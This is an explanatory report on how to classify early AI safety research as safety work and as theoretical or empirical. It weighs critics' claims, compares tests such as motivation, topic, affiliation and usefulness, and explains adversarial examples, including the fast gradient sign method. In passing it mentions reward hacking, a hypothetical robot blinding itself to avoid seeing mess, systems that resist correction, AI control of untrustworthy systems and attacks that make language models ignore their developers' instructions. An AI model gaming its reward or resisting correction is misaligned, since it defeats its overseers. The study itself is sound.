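# Classifying early AI safety research: what counts as safety work, and what counts as theoretical or empirical

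## The claim that early AI safety research neglected empirical work

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper on the meaning of the term, places speculative theoretical work on aligning advanced systems with human interests alongside technical research on adversarial robustness, which is a model's resistance to inputs altered to make it fail. Work in the field includes proving theorems, writing philosophy, and training models and measuring what they do.

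Much of the theoretical work grew out of worry about transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Critics, many of them inside the field, argue that early work (research published from 2014 to 2019) focused too much on theory and neglected machine learning, in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. Here, a paper is theoretical if its main claims rest on proof, formal modelling or conceptual argument, and empirical if they rest on experiments with running systems or measurements of them.

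### The main organisations

Five organisations did much of the work that the critics have in mind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents. The Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom until it closed in 2024, studied threats to humanity's survival, with AI prominent among them. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016 to design machines that learn what people want instead of assuming they know it. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, both had safety teams working alongside the people who built their AI systems. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s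 insularity*, DeepMind began attracting such researchers in the early 2010s by offering more money, time and prestige than universities could for work on alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a trained model).

An organisation's reputation is a poor guide to what its papers contain. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* reproduces a 2016 talk on a new machine-learning research agenda, which started from the possibility that future general-purpose systems will have much in common with present-day machine learning. Such an agenda can still consist entirely of theory. eWeek's *Google Researchers Explore Ways to Ensure Safety of Future AI Systems* reports that DeepMind announced in the same year a partnership with Oxford researchers to develop a "kill switch" for rogue AI systems. The paper behind the announcement consisted of definitions and proofs, although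 DeepMind was famous for experiments.

### The critics' case, and the years it covers

Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside made the fullest case for this claim in 2022, in a series of posts called Pragmatic AI Safety. They described many older approaches to safety as "centered on math and theory" and aimed at strictly futuristic risks, and they thought those approaches had made little progress. "Overtheorizing is a common failure case for solving technical problems," they wrote, and their main example was computer vision. In the 1980s researchers treated vision as applied mathematics, using geometry, control theory and optimisation. Many very able people worked on it this way for years without solving it, and the field advanced once it had large image collections and enough computing power to learn from them.

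The example reflects Hendrycks and Woodside's view of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. They regarded it as mostly engineering. In their view, it has few theories, those theories give limited guidance, and researchers often cannot explain why a method worked, even afterwards. If they are right, researchers will seldom discover what makes such systems safe through whiteboard reasoning, and they can usually run an experiment faster than they can predict its result.

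The claim is less definite for 2014 to 2019 than it first looks. The overtheorising passage bases its warning on the history of AI, not on a count of safety papers, and the series dates its target only loosely ("older approaches"). Hendrycks and Woodside also complained that "until relatively recently" the safety community had spent a very large fraction of its resources on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, leaving too few people on other kinds of deep learning. Reinforcement learning is largely an experimental subject, so if the resources went there, part of the early fault was choosing the wrong kind of machine learning rather than ignoring machine learning altogether. They also allowed that studying alignment empirically before deep learning would have been of little use. That excuse was weaker by 2014, since the image-recognition network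 that set off the deep learning boom dates from 2012.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made a related complaint in an online discussion in 2022. She expected most of the technical work still needed to reduce the risk of AI takeover to be empirical, and she was sceptical of most of the theoretical work she had seen. But she wrote that there was "a lot less good empirical work than in some sense there 'could be'". When others pressed her, she explained that she meant the research under way in 2022 and the credit she expected empirical work to earn in future, not the work done from 2014 to 2019. She thought the shortage arose because people doing empirical work often did not share her picture of the problem, so they studied difficulties she considered less central. They also studied systems far weaker than the ones she worried about. She was complaining about how relevant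 the experiments were to the problem, which counting the papers classified as empirical cannot show.

The replies to Cotra deal with a period closer to the early years. One participant held that most work on the problem so far had been theoretical, and that "empirical" alignment research over the previous five years had mainly produced more capable AI, with almost no progress on alignment. Another asked whether any cautious people had tried empirical alignment research before Redwood Research, a laboratory that opened in 2021. The reply named Geoffrey Irving, Jan Leike, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, who had all been doing empirical work of some kind a few years earlier. The disagreement was therefore over whether the existing experiments counted as safety work, given what they had achieved. Cotra also thought it was largely a matter of semantics whether the writing that first drew attention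 to AI risk was "theoretical research" or advocacy for a problem. If it is classed as advocacy, many of the best-known early texts no longer count as theoretical research.

*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) argues that theory goes astray without experiment. Each step of an argument has a vast number of possible next steps, and the possibilities grow exponentially, so nobody could search them all even if every step were valid. In practice, premises are also uncertain and deductions fallible, so a chain of reasoning soon becomes wrong without evidence to correct the errors. This is a reason to expect a mostly theoretical field to do badly, but it doesn't show that early AI safety research was mostly theoretical.

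Ngo, who worked at OpenAI, recalled in *Richard Ngo's shortform* that the AI safety movement's technical enthusiasm had until recently been "typically more about decision theory or agent foundations than ML itself". He made the remark in passing while discussing how the movement might develop, just after admitting that he was caricaturing the scenarios he was comparing. The topics people discussed with enthusiasm may also differ a good deal from those they published on.

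Two statements from the period resemble the later charge. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, written for Google in June 2016, Olah (2016) called most previous discussion of AI safety risks "very hypothetical and speculative" and said it was essential to ground the concerns in real machine-learning research. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018) reports the view of Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, that the people who shared Elon Musk's fear of superintelligence were "philosophers, social scientists, writers" and not AI researchers. These statements are about public discussion up to mid-2016 and about who worried, not about the papers that safety researchers published over the six years.

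### How the label "AI safety" widened

Olah's remark announced a paper that changed what "AI safety" covered. Many researchers in the field at the time did not want to hear about distant dangers. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, recalled watching all four of that summer's White House symposia on AI and noticing how often researchers insisted that talks should deal only with short-term issues.

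In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, avoided the dispute by recasting safety as the prevention of accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from machine-learning systems. Accidents could arise in three ways. A designer may give the system the wrong objective, so that it causes damage the objective doesn't account for (negative side effects) or finds a way to earn the reward without doing the job (reward hacking). The right objective may take too much time or money to check often, which creates a need for scalable oversight. Or the learning process may cause accidents even when the objective is right, because the system tries something dangerous while it learns (safe exploration) or meets conditions unlike those of its training (distributional shift). The paper illustrates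 all five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase or switch off its own vision to avoid seeing any mess.

An old worry about side effects was that a powerful system would wreck things its goal left out. Amodei and colleagues turned this into a question about what to add to a reward function, the formula that scores the system's behaviour. The simplest answer is to subtract a penalty for the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the environment's present state, sᵢ, and its starting state, s₀. But the system would then resist every change, including natural ones and people's actions. A better version compares the future under the system's own behaviour with the future under a passive policy, in which it does almost nothing, and penalises only the difference. Doing nothing is not always harmless, though (a robot might be carrying a heavy box), and the result depends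 heavily on how one represents the environment. For example, a spinning fan can count as constant or as constantly changing. A student could begin testing such penalties in a small simulated environment within a week, without taking a position on superintelligence.

Amodei and colleagues openly set superintelligence aside. They thought that extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and they preferred problems that were ready for experimentation. They proposed experiments for each of the five problems but reported no experiments of their own, so the best-known call for empirical safety research is, on a strict reading, a theoretical paper. They strongly supported work on privacy, security and fairness but treated these subjects as separate from accidents.

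Other people used the label more broadly. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the UK's AI safety institute, dates the adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015 and interprets it as an effort to make concern about extinction respectable by grouping it with problems like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. The essay cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. This is one insider's reading of the motive, and Amodei and colleagues said they chose their framing for precision. The effect on the label's meaning is easier to confirm. By the essay's account, a fellow research director at the institute called himself an AI safety researcher but not an "AI existential safety" researcher, and people worried about extinction had popularised the longer term to undo the dilution that had seemed useful a few years before. "AI alignment" gained ground in the same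 period as a name for the narrower problem of a superintelligent system that pursues the wrong goals.

Researchers also described the same body of work in two ways. Hendrycks had helped write a 2021 survey of open problems in machine-learning safety for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. He and Woodside later covered many of the same areas for readers who cared mainly about that risk. They included adversarial robustness, although they noted that it was better known in mainstream machine learning than in the safety community. A paper on it might belong to either community, and its text might not show which.

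### How people drew the lines in 2018

In 2018, Open Philanthropy held a workshop for its AI Fellows, a group of researchers it supported. Participants ran into the same confusion, and one of them sorted the field by time horizon. Short-term work dealt with the practical risks of deploying machine learning now, such as tampering with training data, undesirable bias and the opacity of models. Mid-term work dealt with stronger and more widely used future systems, including how to specify and supervise their rewards, prevent side effects and keep the systems under control. This was close to the agenda of *Concrete Problems*. Long-term work dealt with how to align a superintelligence with human values, and how to preserve that alignment while the system improved itself.

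Only the long-term category was described as theoretical. The mid-term category allowed for experiments, and its researchers were already testing learning agents in tiny artificial worlds, hoping the lessons would apply to far stronger systems. So in 2018, how much early safety research counted as theoretical depended on which time horizons one included, and a reader who counted only long-term work as safety would have found theory almost by definition.

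The categories also overlapped. The same participant named interpretability and adversarial attacks as examples of medium-horizon safety work, then listed the lack of interpretability among the short-term risks, and preferred to call the short-term category "machine learning security". A deeper doubt was whether mid-term work would help with long-term dangers at all. Engineers who worked on clearing horse manure from city streets in the 1890s contributed nothing to the safety of cars, and today's methods might be just as specific to today's kind of AI. On this view, a good deal of safety research could equally have been described as improving machine learning. If that is right, the "safety" label on an early paper is little evidence of whether it would have been written without concern about AI's dangers.

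### The two decisions behind any count

To test the claim of neglect, we have to decide whether each paper is safety research and whether it is theoretical or empirical. People who know the field well disagree about both. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* credits universities with a large share of the work. In the comments, one reader objected that most people doing safety research in academia had advisers without good ideas about long-term alignment. Another noted that the post listed nine safety-relevant achievements by academics over two decades, and considered two achievements by the safety community in a single year more important than any of the nine. A strict reader could use objections like these to exclude most university research, much of which is experimental.

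Suppose a boundary rule (a stated rule for what falls inside a category) admits N papers, of which E are empirical, so the empirical share is E/N. If a looser rule also admits k papers on adversarial robustness, all of them experimental, the share becomes (E + k)/(N + k), which is higher whenever the original set contained any theory. If k is large relative to N, the new papers largely determine the share. Classifying papers by method changes only the numerator. If m of the other N − E papers contain both theorems and experiments, the share can be anywhere from E/N to (E + m)/N, depending on how one classifies them. A claim of neglect also requires a threshold for how low a share counts as neglect.

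## Tests for deciding whether a paper is safety research

A rule for deciding whether a paper is safety research can depend on why the authors did the work, what the work is about, who did or paid for it, or how useful it turned out to be. People compiling lists of safety papers have tried several of these rules, usually in combination. The rules lead to different mistakes, some of which affect experimental papers much more than theoretical ones.

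### Why the authors did the research

The motivation test classifies a paper by why the research was done. Riedel and Deibel (2020) give an unusually explicit version in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. They were compiling research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI) to help donors compare organisations and to give later reviewers a starting point. A paper qualifies if the challenge of making TAI turn out well directly motivates its contents, and if the contents substantively inform that challenge. It need not mention TAI, because Riedel and Deibel wanted to be fair to authors who leave the subject out for the sake of appearances. They also wanted to avoid listing every paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model), because they thought that work was motivated by near-term safety and by interest in capabilities (what AI systems can do). They conceded that judging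 motivation is "inherently subjective".

Their other criteria are easier to apply. A paper must have substantive content on safety, not only on capabilities, and it must be written for researchers, but it doesn't need to be peer reviewed. The requirement about readers is one answer to Cotra's doubt about whether early writing on AI risk was research or advocacy. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* counts because it has substantial research content, while an article that only tries to recruit researchers does not.

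Riedel and Deibel also divided the list into technical safety, which concerns the design and understanding of TAI systems, and meta safety, which covers forecasting, governance and strategy. Papers on governance seldom report machine-learning experiments, so including meta safety will usually lower the share of papers counted as empirical.

In the comments on the database, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt objected that people who try to judge motivation may end up relying on an organisation's brand. Riedel replied that he was using "motivation" in a technical sense, to mean whatever distinguishes a topic from the others someone might study. In practice, he meant whether the topic was "unusually likely to lead to TAI safety results down the line", regardless of the author's altruism. As a proxy, he looked for papers that TAI safety researchers are unusually likely to want to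 read and that donors to the field will want to fund.

This is close to a forecast of usefulness, and it fits poorly with the published criteria, in which Riedel and Deibel said their ultimate aim was to support researchers motivated by TAI safety and help them find one another. Judging by usefulness and judging by motive lead to different classifications for a researcher who fears catastrophe but works on ordinary image recognition, and for one who has never thought about catastrophe but proves a theorem that the field needs. A label in the database may be based on either.

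Riedel had four requirements for a workable rule:

- It must not depend on a paper's importance or quality, which he and Deibel could not assess.
- It must include papers that are explicitly about TAI safety.
- It must not include a paper merely because it is relevant to TAI safety, since there are far too many such papers.
- It must not exclude a paper merely because it fails to mention TAI safety, since he wanted to support people at institutions where mentioning it would seem "too weird".

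He could imagine giving up the automatic inclusion of explicit papers or the protection for papers that don't mention TAI. He would not give up the ban on quality judgements or the limit on merely relevant papers, because the database was a side project and the workload would have become unmanageable without them.

Steinhardt pointed out that these requirements leave the hard judgement calls open, and Riedel agreed that they restrict what the rule can be but don't supply one. The limit on merely relevant papers probably affects a count the most. Riedel justified it by a shortage of time, which is a good reason when compiling a list but doesn't show that the omitted papers weren't safety research. Most of those papers presumably come from mainstream machine learning and are therefore experimental.

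In practice, it is hard to avoid excluding papers because they don't mention TAI. Steinhardt asked Riedel to imagine a small group at MIRI working on verification (proving mathematically that a system will stay within set limits) and getting little attention from academics. He expected the group's papers to pass the criteria reliably, while the university papers that had made verification a thriving subject might not. Riedel thought this was possible because MIRI would spell out the connection to TAI. That would make the connection easier for a non-expert like him to see, or might trick him into overestimating it. He said he would leave out the imaginary MIRI papers too, to be consistent.

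An author's willingness to write about TAI can therefore affect the label even under a rule meant to exclude that factor. University experimenters probably had more reason than MIRI to avoid mentioning TAI, because talk of distant dangers was unwelcome in 2016.

Doubtful cases are also decided differently depending on their subject. Riedel and Deibel generally included articles on the foundations of decision theory for artificial general intelligence and generally excluded articles on the safety of self-driving cars. They erred on the side of including more speculative papers, where it is harder to tell safety research from other research. But when Steinhardt pointed to inconsistencies among papers from the big laboratories, Riedel said he would lean heavily towards including none of them. Doubtful conceptual papers tend to be included and doubtful experimental ones excluded, which unintentionally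 raises the share of papers that are theoretical.

### Whether the paper would have appeared anyway

Riedel and Deibel ended their motivation criterion with a counterfactual test, which excluded a paper if its authors would likely have written it even without concern about TAI. The test is useful because it isolates what the concern added. If the critics' complaint is that people worried about TAI contributed little to machine learning, papers that would have appeared anyway aren't evidence against it.

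To apply the test, a reader imagines a world in which nobody does research for the sake of TAI safety and judges whether the paper would still exist. Riedel did this for Hendrycks's robustness research and thought he would probably leave it out if he were classifying it again. Steinhardt disagreed. He accepted that similar papers would probably have come out within three years, but thought it unreasonable to require a paper to be that hard to replace. He added that most of the listed papers from DeepMind and the Center for Human-Compatible AI would also fail the test, and Riedel said he would drop most of DeepMind's robustness papers too.

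Riedel and Steinhardt asked slightly different questions. Riedel asked whether the paper depended on concern about TAI, and Steinhardt asked how soon someone else would have produced something similar. The answer to Steinhardt's question depends on the delay allowed. Most machine-learning papers look replaceable within three years, because many groups work on the same problems, but far fewer look replaceable within three months.

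The test also works against papers on popular subjects. Companies, public funders and mainstream researchers had their own reasons to want image classifiers that don't break, but hardly any reason to want a decision theory for idealised agents. Empirical papers will therefore fail the test more often than papers on agent foundations, even if their authors sincerely worried about catastrophe. Papers selected this way will look theoretical almost regardless of what research the community did.

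The influence of earlier papers causes a further difficulty. *Concrete Problems* might not have been written without concern about TAI. If it drew mainstream researchers towards distributional shift, some later papers on that topic might not exist without that concern either, and nobody can observe which ones.

### A looser test of stated motives

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used a much looser motivation criterion to study which risks peer-reviewed safety research addresses and what remedies it proposes. They searched two indexes of academic publications, Web of Science and Scopus, finishing in November 2023. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a term for AI or machine learning and a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also required a word connected with some stage in a system's life, from design to removal, but this can't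 have narrowed the search much because the permitted words included "model", "system" and "data".

The search produced 2,666 papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh added 117 more by snowball sampling, following citations outward from 11 influential papers. They read titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383 papers, about one in seven. They removed a paper if it was not mainly about AI, if its stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI algorithms, or if its contribution applied only to one very specific domain.

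Their definition of a safety motive is much broader than Riedel and Deibel's, since wanting a classifier to cope with badly labelled data can be enough. But their standard of evidence is stricter, because the authors have to state the motive. A paper written only about accuracy would fail this test even if its author privately worried about TAI, though it might still qualify for Riedel and Deibel's database.

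Under the wide criterion, the largest group of papers in the review deals with noise and outliers in data. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contains the research on agents that modify themselves or resist correction, along with arguments about superintelligence. The review also misses some work on agent foundations, such as papers on idealised decision-makers whose titles, abstracts and keywords lack the search terms. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh left out most preprints, as well as online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they described as central to safety discussion in some communities. Their choice of where to search therefore helped determine what counted as safety research, and it probably excluded early conceptual work more often than experiments.

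They also argued that tying the label "AI safety" to existential risk could shut out researchers who approach safety from other angles, lead the public to think the field is only about extinction, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt such predictions. They proposed treating AI safety as a continuation of the safety engineering practised in fields like aviation and nuclear power, without denying that existential risk deserves study. They thought the usual division into near-term and long-term problems was too simple, because adversarial robustness and corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it) matter on both timescales.

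Someone can accept these arguments about the consequences of a definition without accepting that the review proves the field is broad. A search for "robust" was bound to find robustness research. The review does show that many papers state safety as one of their aims, but a person who reserves "AI safety" for catastrophic risk could accept that and keep the same definition.

### What the paper is about

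The topic test sorts papers by subject, regardless of motive. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) wrote a detailed version for its Research Almanac, which tracks trends in AI research. Analysts at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology labelled articles by hand and refined the definition over several rounds. ETO then used their labels to build a classifier that could apply the definition to a very large number of articles.

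ETO defines safety research as work focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. Safety has to be the main subject, so a short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated article isn't enough. The link to safe use must also be direct. An article arguing that developers should favour utilitarian ethics because it is superior to duty-based ethics would probably not count, but one on how to make AI systems follow utilitarian values probably would. The harm must come directly from what a system does, which excludes an article on how AI might eventually destabilise certain kinds of government. Where developers haven't stated what a system is for, ETO assumes that they don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn, so a credit-scoring system that illegally discriminates is failing at its intended function.

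ETO usually counts research on robustness, explainability, undesired bias, reward specification, alignment with human values, monitoring and control, and testing in real conditions as safety research. It usually excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning, although Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted privacy violations among the risks that safety research addresses. It also excludes normative arguments about what fairness is, studies of the AI research community, and research agendas.

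A topic test is easier to check than a judgement about motive, since two readers can compare the same abstract with the same list. It also treats a doctoral student and a DeepMind employee alike. But a topic word in the abstract should not be enough for a paper to qualify. One reinforcement-learning manuscript in the dataset *tai safety research* reports better robustness to noisy observations than earlier methods, but it is labelled "not TAI safety research". Its main subject is how to train an agent stably and efficiently. ETO's definition would probably exclude it too, both for that reason and because ETO considers papers less likely to qualify when they offer benchmark gains as critical evidence of their value.

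The drawback of a topic test is that it counts work by people who never thought about catastrophic risk. Under ETO's definition, for example, an engineer who makes a classifier robust to a dirty camera lens has done safety research. ETO calls the definition broad by design and warns that readers with longer-term concerns may have a different body of research in mind.

ETO's criteria count against conceptual papers. ETO excludes research agendas, and it considers a paper less likely to qualify if its main contribution is reframing a problem, defining questions for future research or something similarly abstract. If an article's argument or its relevance to AI is unclear, ETO's annotators have to assume that it doesn't qualify. A young field still defining its problems will produce many papers of this kind. *Concrete Problems* is largely a research agenda, so it would ordinarily be excluded,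 although the experiments it proposed would qualify. MIRI set out its agent foundations programme in what it called a technical research agenda, so that document would be excluded too. A proof about idealised agents is also at a disadvantage because it doesn't concern any system that someone might deploy.

ETO allows some theory, since it counts analytic commentary and review papers as research, and a theoretical paper on specifying rewards could qualify. But it excludes papers when in doubt, whereas Riedel and Deibel included speculative papers they were unsure about. Two careful compilers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the claim of neglect just because they handle doubtful papers differently.

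### Who did or funded the research

The easiest way to find safety papers is to ask the organisations that produce them. Riedel and Deibel named 17 safety organisations, including the five described at the start of this report, and almost all of them replied to requests for missing papers. Riedel and Deibel linked a paper to an organisation if the paper gave it as an author's affiliation or acknowledged its funding, and in a few cases they relied on what the organisation told them. They filled other gaps from the references in review articles. Their own analysis used only papers linked to one of the 17, in effect adding an affiliation test to the motivation test, because they thought the search for unaffiliated papers was too noisy to give reliable numbers.

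For example, Steinhardt noted that the list included AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues wrote with co-authors at DeepMind, but not Hendrycks's other first-author paper from that year, on common corruptions and perturbations of images. The omitted paper had four times as many citations and would easily have topped the 2019 ranking. Steinhardt said the main difference was DeepMind's involvement, and he thought the bias probably affected junior doctoral students most.

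Riedel answered that the database favoured safety organisations over others, and small ones over large ones, because the small ones tended to reply to emails. He admitted that he had no easy way to track unaffiliated researchers, which was unfair to them. Steinhardt suggested following citations and checking researchers' personal web pages. Riedel and Deibel had tried both, but they found too few new papers per hour, and neither had the expertise to tell which citations were worth following.

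Judging by affiliation also counts too many papers as safety research. Riedel noted that the Center for Human-Compatible AI, OpenAI and DeepMind describe themselves as at least partly focused on safety but also do a great deal of research that is unrelated to it or concerned only with the near term. Someone who treats affiliation as evidence of motive may classify a DeepMind robustness paper as safety research but a university paper on the same problem as ordinary machine learning.

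Redwood Research ran an adversarial training project similar to earlier projects at Meta, where researchers collected text examples chosen to make a model fail. Dan H, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether Meta researchers without any special worry about existential risk were also doing alignment research, if Redwood's project counted as exciting alignment research.

Leaving out university papers will tend to lower the empirical share of early work, since many of them report experiments, while including the laboratories' ordinary machine-learning papers will raise it. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without classifying the missing papers. Affiliation counts also miss work that organisations don't publish or don't claim. By 2020 MIRI did not publish its research by default, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports such research, didn't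 require researchers to acknowledge its help. Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage only from 2016, so a count based on their list gives little information about 2014 and 2015.

### How useful the research proved

Another possible test is whether a paper turned out to help. Steinhardt proposed a mild version. He agreed that a list shouldn't include every paper on robustness, but thought it should perhaps include early work that opened up an important line of research relevant to TAI, such as the first papers on adversarial examples. Riedel was open to the idea but said he was in no position to judge which papers were notable. A plain citation count wouldn't be enough, because he would need to know how often TAI safety papers had cited the work. Counting those citations requires already having decided which papers are TAI safety papers, so the test is circular.

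Hindsight is the bigger problem for a historical count. Someone classifying a 2015 paper in 2020 may include it because of what others had built on it by then, and someone classifying it in 2026 may disagree, although the text is the same. A usefulness test also excludes work that led nowhere. If early theory mostly failed, as its critics believe, the test will remove most of the theoretical papers and make the early field look more empirical than it was. The data would then not show the neglect of empirical work that the critics complain about.

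Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, opposed sorting research by its effects, though he was discussing the narrower distinction between alignment research and capabilities research. Great research often connects subfields in ways that are hard to foresee, as when physicists studying the stars arrived at laws that govern objects on earth. A single method can also advance both alignment and capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, made language models both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks. MIRI kept its agent foundations research secret partly because it thought the work might advance capabilities. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, and those who think alignment is very hard are more likely to regard existing research as useless or harmful. Most machine-learning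 research is neither alignment nor capabilities research in Ngo's sense, because it improves performance in narrow areas and is unlikely to generalise far.

Ngo suggested looking instead for two features of the research itself. Alignment researchers mainly want to prevent a system's worst behaviour, however rare, while most machine-learning researchers try to improve average performance. Alignment also needs a scientific understanding of systems, especially of the processes inside them. He compared most machine-learning researchers to the behaviourist psychologists of the mid-twentieth century, who studied patterns of behaviour and held that science could not study mental states. Combining the two features gives a grid, which he filled with typical examples:

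| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Scaling means building larger models, AI control means preventing harm from systems that may be untrustworthy, and mechanistic interpretability means working out how a trained network produces its results. Ngo defined alignment research as work near the bottom-right corner of his grid and capabilities research as work near the top left, with a spectrum between them. He called the exact placement of each subfield subjective. For example, he put adversarial robustness in the engineering row because the best defences seemed makeshift to him, although he acknowledged a good deal of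 rigorous science on the subject.

Applying this grid to early work would partly settle the question of neglect in advance. Agent foundations, probably the most theoretical subject in the field, is in the alignment corner, while the large experimental literature on adversarial examples is two rows away. One axis also measures how far research seeks principled understanding, so a paper's method helps determine whether it counts as alignment research, and the classification then uses method again to separate theory from experiment. The grid also describes the field as it was in 2024. Ngo himself remarked that the typical adversarial attack used to be an image that fooled a classifier, and that attacks now also include ways of making language models ignore their developers' instructions.

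Replying to Ngo, one commenter preferred to call work alignment research when the researcher's main goal is to find out how to make AI systems aligned. The commenter thought motives were easier to judge than effects because people usually state them. Ngo objected that many interpretability researchers just want to know how neural networks work. He said that under this definition, someone who had read all of Olah's interpretability research would still have to find out how close Olah was to the safety community to know whether he was an alignment researcher. He thought the definition would favour insiders, and pointed out that curiosity had driven many great scientific breakthroughs. The commenter agreed that grantmakers should judge proposals by how useful they seem for alignment, and explained that the definition was meant mainly as advice to researchers choosing what to work on.

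People who judged research by its usefulness also disagreed. Ngo thought Olah had done more than almost anyone else to benefit alignment. Another participant, who had his own detailed view of the alignment problem, found Olah's work interesting but nearly irrelevant to it. A later reviewer of *Defining alignment research* wanted to add standards, including precise mathematical statements and a theory that covers humans as well as machines, because aligning a system means aligning it to somebody. Few experiments from 2014 to 2019 would do well by those standards.

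### One paper under every test

Suppose that in 2018 two doctoral students at a university with no safety group publish a conference paper. They trained an image classifier to detect pictures unlike anything in its training data and refer them to a person, and they tested it on several standard image collections. In the abstract, they write that classifiers in hospitals and cars need to be safe, and they never mention advanced AI anywhere in the paper. A government grant paid for the work. One of the students chose the topic after reading *Concrete Problems*, because she worries about catastrophe, but she has told no one.

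| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation, as the author's own reasons | Depends on the evidence | In if someone interviews the student, out if someone only reads the paper |
| Motivation, in Riedel's sense | Uncertain | Depends on whether spotting unfamiliar inputs seems unusually likely to help with TAI |
| Counterfactual | Probably out | Hospitals and carmakers want the method anyway |
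| Stated motivation, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh applied it | In | The abstract gives a safety motive, and the method is general |
| Topic, as ETO defines it | Probably in | Distribution shift is on the list, but heavy reliance on benchmark gains would count against it |
| Affiliation | Out | No safety organisation employed the students or funded the work |
| Later usefulness | Unknown in 2018 | Depends on whether safety researchers build on it |
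| Ngo's grid | Near neither corner | It deals with unusual failures, but by engineering |

If one of the students had spent the previous summer at DeepMind and listed it as an affiliation, the paper would have passed the affiliation test with exactly the same experiment. The paper is empirical by any ordinary definition, so counting it as safety research raises the early field's empirical share.

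## Adversarial robustness and formal verification

Riedel and Steinhardt disagreed mainly about papers on whether tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. Some of these papers show that such changes can, and others prove that none can for a particular classifier and image. Whether they count as safety research depends partly on what they contain and why they were written.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

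Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changing an image's pixels by amounts too small to see can make a neural network misclassify it. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that made the network assign l to x + r. Solving that problem exactly is hard, so they ran a numerical search that penalised both the size of r and the network's failure to output l. The search succeeded for every image they tried on every network they studied. With barely visible changes to a series of photographs, they got AlexNet, the 2012 network behind the deep learning boom, to label them all "ostrich".

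Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard for people to read, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues also trained networks on separate halves of the data. Changes designed to fool a network trained on one half, enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, made a network trained on the other half misread 43% of the digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The weakness was therefore not specific to one network or one set of training images.

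Their reasons for the work were scientific. They wanted to know what networks learn, and were puzzled that networks that generalise so well could fail on images that people can't tell from ordinary ones. They also hoped to improve accuracy, and found that training a small network on altered digits brought its error rate on ordinary digits below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a standard training method. They did not mention security or safety.

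Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas others had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, giving wᵀx. Changing the input by η adds wᵀη to the total. If no input value may change by more than ε, the total rises most when each value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that η = ε sign(w). If the weights have an average size of m, the total then rises by εmn. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, it rises by 1 when there are 1,000 inputs and by 100 when there are 100,000. Images have many input values, so invisible changes can add up to a large effect.

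Goodfellow and colleagues thought deep networks were close enough to linear for the same trick to work on them. Their fast gradient sign method calculates how the training error J responds to each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error:

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. With ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network on both ordinary and altered digits, a technique called adversarial training, and the error rate on altered digits fell to 17.9%. They valued the technique largely because it also reduced errors on ordinary digits. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they did not mention security or safety.

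*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested their explanation by computing where a network switches from one linear piece to another, and found evidence against it. An image and its adversarial counterpart lay on different pieces, and the network was more nonlinear in the adversarial direction than in a random one.

Because neither founding paper gives a safety motive, a compiler who requires authors to state one would leave both out.

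### Proofs that no small change can alter the output

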